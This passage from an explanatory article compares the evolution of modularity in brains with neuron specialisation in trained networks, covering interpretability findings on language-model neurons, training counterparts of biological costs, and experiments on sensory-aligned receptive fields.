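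*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata, argues that researchers misread this evidence. Cammarata, who works at the AI interpretability company Goodfire, retrained Inception v1 with later improvements in network design, keeping the size and training data the same. In the improved network, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In smaller networks, neurons covered broader concepts, such as all cars instead of one kind of car, but did not combine unrelated ones. If this holds generally, a shortage of neurons makes each one less specific without making it respond to unrelated concepts.

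A neuron in the language model Qwen3-32B can have one function when its activity is positive and another when it is negative. A preliminary audit estimated that about 90 percent of these directions, or "poles", have one main function, about 7 percent have two related functions, and the remaining 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. If a neuron's two poles were independent, about 81 percent of neurons would have one main function at each pole, though for some of them the two functions would differ.

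The estimate also depends on what counts as one job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata treats this as a single job that grew, but a stricter judge might count two. Such choices and better tools probably explain part of the contrast with a 2023 OpenAI project, which could interpret only about 1.7 percent of a language model's neurons, even by its most generous measure.

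A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested neurons by their effects. In a mixture-of-experts version of Qwen, most neurons had a single role or one role that mattered far more than the rest, though some were mixed. Given only a short description of a neuron, an AI system could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Switching off the weakest 92 percent of the experts' neuron activations on each token raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent.

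*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) reports that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts to the model's output at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases. The same neuron may still respond to unrelated inputs at different times. For example, one neuron promotes the name "John" in text about the Gospel of John and also in text about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, so it has a single effect on the output despite its mixed inputs. Neuroscientists who study mixed selectivity usually look at what activates a neuron, so by their standard this finding does not show that neurons are specialised.

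These results do not mean that a language model keeps each ability in its own part. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a single fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented related concepts. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons a model needs per token to keep its prediction error within 2.9 percent of normal. The number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest, though as a share of all neurons it fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. Predictions therefore depend on many thousands of neurons, even if each neuron may be easy to describe.

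Some researchers doubt that the new results change much. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimates that less than 0.01 percent of the best models' inner workings is understood. This does not contradict Cammarata's estimate, because knowing what most neurons respond to is only a small part of knowing how a model works. The narrower finding is still useful for explaining brain modularity, since it suggests that largely single-purpose units can arise without a wiring cost.

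### Counterparts of the biological pressures

Training changes all the weights together in small gradient steps, each in the direction that reduces the error. The table gives the closest counterpart of each biological pressure.

| Biological pressure | Counterpart in training | Usual in practice? |
|---|---|---|
| Short connections | Penalty on distance | No, units have no positions |
| Few connections | Sparsity penalty | Sometimes |
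| Low energy use | Weight decay, activity penalty | Weight decay often, activity penalty seldom |
| Non-negative firing | ReLU units | In some networks |
| Changing goals | Several tasks, in turn or together | Often |
| Mutation | Gradient steps | Yes |

Artificial networks became more modular on average when their training penalized connection length. Ordinary training has no such penalty, so the biological result about connection length carries over only if researchers add one.

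A sparsity penalty carries over better because it does not require units to have positions. The penalty greatly increased functional specialisation in the networks of Shi and colleagues. The evidence on structural modularity is harder to interpret because removing links raises the modularity score Q even in random networks.

The energy cost of biological brains has two counterparts in artificial networks, weight decay and activity penalties. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which in the simplest kind of training has the same effect as penalising squared strengths. In the matrix model of Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, such a penalty worked against modules. Weight decay, the most common counterpart of a biological cost, therefore does not push networks towards structural modularity. An activity penalty corresponds more closely to the energy that neurons use for signalling.

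Dorrell and colleagues describe rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero whenever their total input is negative, as a common analogue of non-negative firing, and weight decay as a common analogue of economical connections. Their networks separated an object's identity from its location only under the biological constraints, so the result carries over to small trained networks, at least for what single units represent.

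The energy theory probably does not explain the single-purpose neurons in current language models. It relies on the fact that a mixed neuron may need a high baseline to keep its firing rate above zero. In the Qwen models, a neuron multiplies a gate by a second signal that can be positive or negative, so its activity can fall below zero and it needs no baseline. Language models are also seldom trained with a penalty on activity. If most of their neurons still serve one main purpose, something else must favour separation.

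Interference is one explanation that may carry over. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that storing concepts in overlapping combinations everywhere would create too much noise. Linsefors expects this overlap mainly in the residual stream, the shared channel through which a model's layers pass information, and not in the neurons that process it. The argument resembles Espinosa-Soto and Wagner's explanation of modularity in gene networks, but it concerns the content of single neurons, while the gene networks developed separate groups of links.

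### Changing goals when every weight can move

In one simple case, the theory of modularly varying goals carries over exactly. In the matrix model, the network climbs the slope of a fitness function, which is also what gradient training does with the sign reversed. Under the first goal alone, the two links to the first output settle at (½, ½). The second goal asks for an output of 1 from the input (1, −1), but the network gives ½ − ½ = 0. The slope of the squared error,

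$$(a_{11} - a_{12} - 1)^2$$

tells training to raise $a_{11}$ and lower $a_{12}$ by equal amounts. From (½, ½), this leads straight to (1, 0), the modular solution. If training leaves out the small penalty on link strength, the network stays there when the first goal returns, because (1, 0) satisfies both.

The argument is weaker for Kashtan and Alon's logic circuits, where no circuit could satisfy both goals. Those populations probably became modular because a modular circuit was only a few mutations away from meeting either goal. Gradient steps remove much of that advantage because they can change a thousand weights as easily as two, so a non-modular network might adapt to a new goal almost as fast as a modular one. Modules could still help by protecting what the network has already learned, but training would be less likely to preserve them only because they require few changes.

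Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, are interested in this question. Wentworth expected trained networks, like organisms, to develop modules that reflect the structure of their environment. A June 2022 follow-up to *Evolution of Modularity* listed ten experiments on modularity for others to run, so the people working on the topic still considered basic questions open. Researchers cannot answer them with the matrix example, because it is linear and its two goals are compatible.

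Language model training is also not much like modularly varying goals, because it mixes text on many subjects at every step, and the text itself usually indicates which task applies. It is closer to the setup of Espinosa-Soto and Wagner, who required one network to produce several activity patterns. Training on several tasks does not always produce strong specialisation. The networks of Shi and colleagues learned five arithmetic rules together but specialised only weakly without a sparsity penalty.

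Fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further for a new purpose, is a better match for a change of goal. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that fine-tuned models reuse the functions their neurons acquired during the original training. Kashtan and Alon's populations similarly kept their XOR modules and changed how the results were combined. But the models' neurons had these functions before the goal changed, so their reuse does not show that changing goals create specialised parts.

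### Gradient steps and mutations

In simulations by Friedlander and colleagues, mutations that multiplied the strength of a link produced sparse networks, which were also modular if the task was divisible, but mutations that added a random amount did not. A gradient step adds an amount to each weight, so it seems to resemble the additive mutations.

It behaves partly like the first kind when a signal passes through two layers. Suppose the links along a path have strengths $a$ and $b$, so that the path as a whole has strength $ab$. The error affects $a$ in proportion to $b$, and $b$ in proportion to $a$. For a small step of size $\eta$, the strength of the path changes by about

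$$\Delta(ab) = -\eta\, g\,(a^2 + b^2)$$

where $g$ is the slope of the error with respect to the path's strength. If both links have a strength of 1, the bracket is 2. If both have a strength of 0.1, it is 0.02. The first path is a hundred times as strong and changes a hundred times as fast, so weak paths tend to stay weak, as they did under multiplicative mutation.

Training might therefore favour sparse solutions without any penalty. But this is only a calculation, and it leaves out the random variation that let Friedlander's populations drift along the line of solutions. Bullinaria's results suggest that the learning rule can also affect whether modules form. So evidence from evolving populations does not automatically apply to trained networks, even if the task and the costs are the same.

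### Copying the wiring without the cost

Engineers could copy the connection patterns that metabolic and wiring constraints produced in brains without imposing those constraints on an artificial network. For example, many neurons in the ear and the visual cortex receive input from a narrow range of frequencies or a small part of the visual field (the neuron's receptive field). Connecting each neuron to neighbouring inputs saves wire in a brain, but an artificial network gains nothing from shorter wires, so local connections would have to help it in some other way.

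Adorante, Spieler and Levina (2026), in *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity*, tested this on recordings of spoken digits, which a model of the inner ear had divided into 700 frequency channels. Each unit received a band of 74 neighbouring channels in one group of networks, and about the same number of randomly chosen channels in the other. They trained ten networks for each condition.

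The networks with frequency bands were more accurate at every network size. Scrambling the order of the channels, so that each band contained unrelated frequencies, removed this advantage, even though the number of connections and the overlap between bands stayed the same. The restricted wiring therefore helped only because it grouped neighbouring frequencies, which are related in speech.

In two visual tasks, brain-like wiring helped only when it followed a feature of the input that mattered for the task. Giving each unit input about one direction of motion helped with recognising hand gestures, but giving each unit one patch of the image did not. Patches did help with recognising objects in still pictures that moved in front of a camera. Direction was no help there because every picture moved in the same way.

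The advantage also depended on what a single unit could do. Each unit had several internal memory variables, and adding more narrowed the gap between structured and random wiring. The gap disappeared on spoken digits, but a small one remained on gestures. Wiring that helps a network of simple units may therefore add little to a network of more capable ones.

This study fixed the number of connections and did not vary their length, so it did not test whether saving wire shapes receptive fields. In a further experiment that came closer to testing the effect of a cost, Adorante and colleagues gave each unit all 700 channels, which led to lower accuracy on new recordings than the frequency bands did. When they then added a sparsity penalty on the input weights, most weights fell to zero and the rest gathered in broad, overlapping frequency bands, although the penalty did not depend on which channels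 were neighbours. The bands must therefore have come from the sounds and the task. Local wiring in a sensory area could similarly reflect which inputs are useful together, as well as the savings from short connections.

The penalty improved accuracy, but the networks with built-in bands were still more accurate. Copying the arrangement worked better on this task than letting training find one under a penalty, because the researchers already knew that frequency mattered. Engineers seldom know in advance which features of a task should determine the wiring, and in the gesture and picture experiments a wrong choice removed the benefit.
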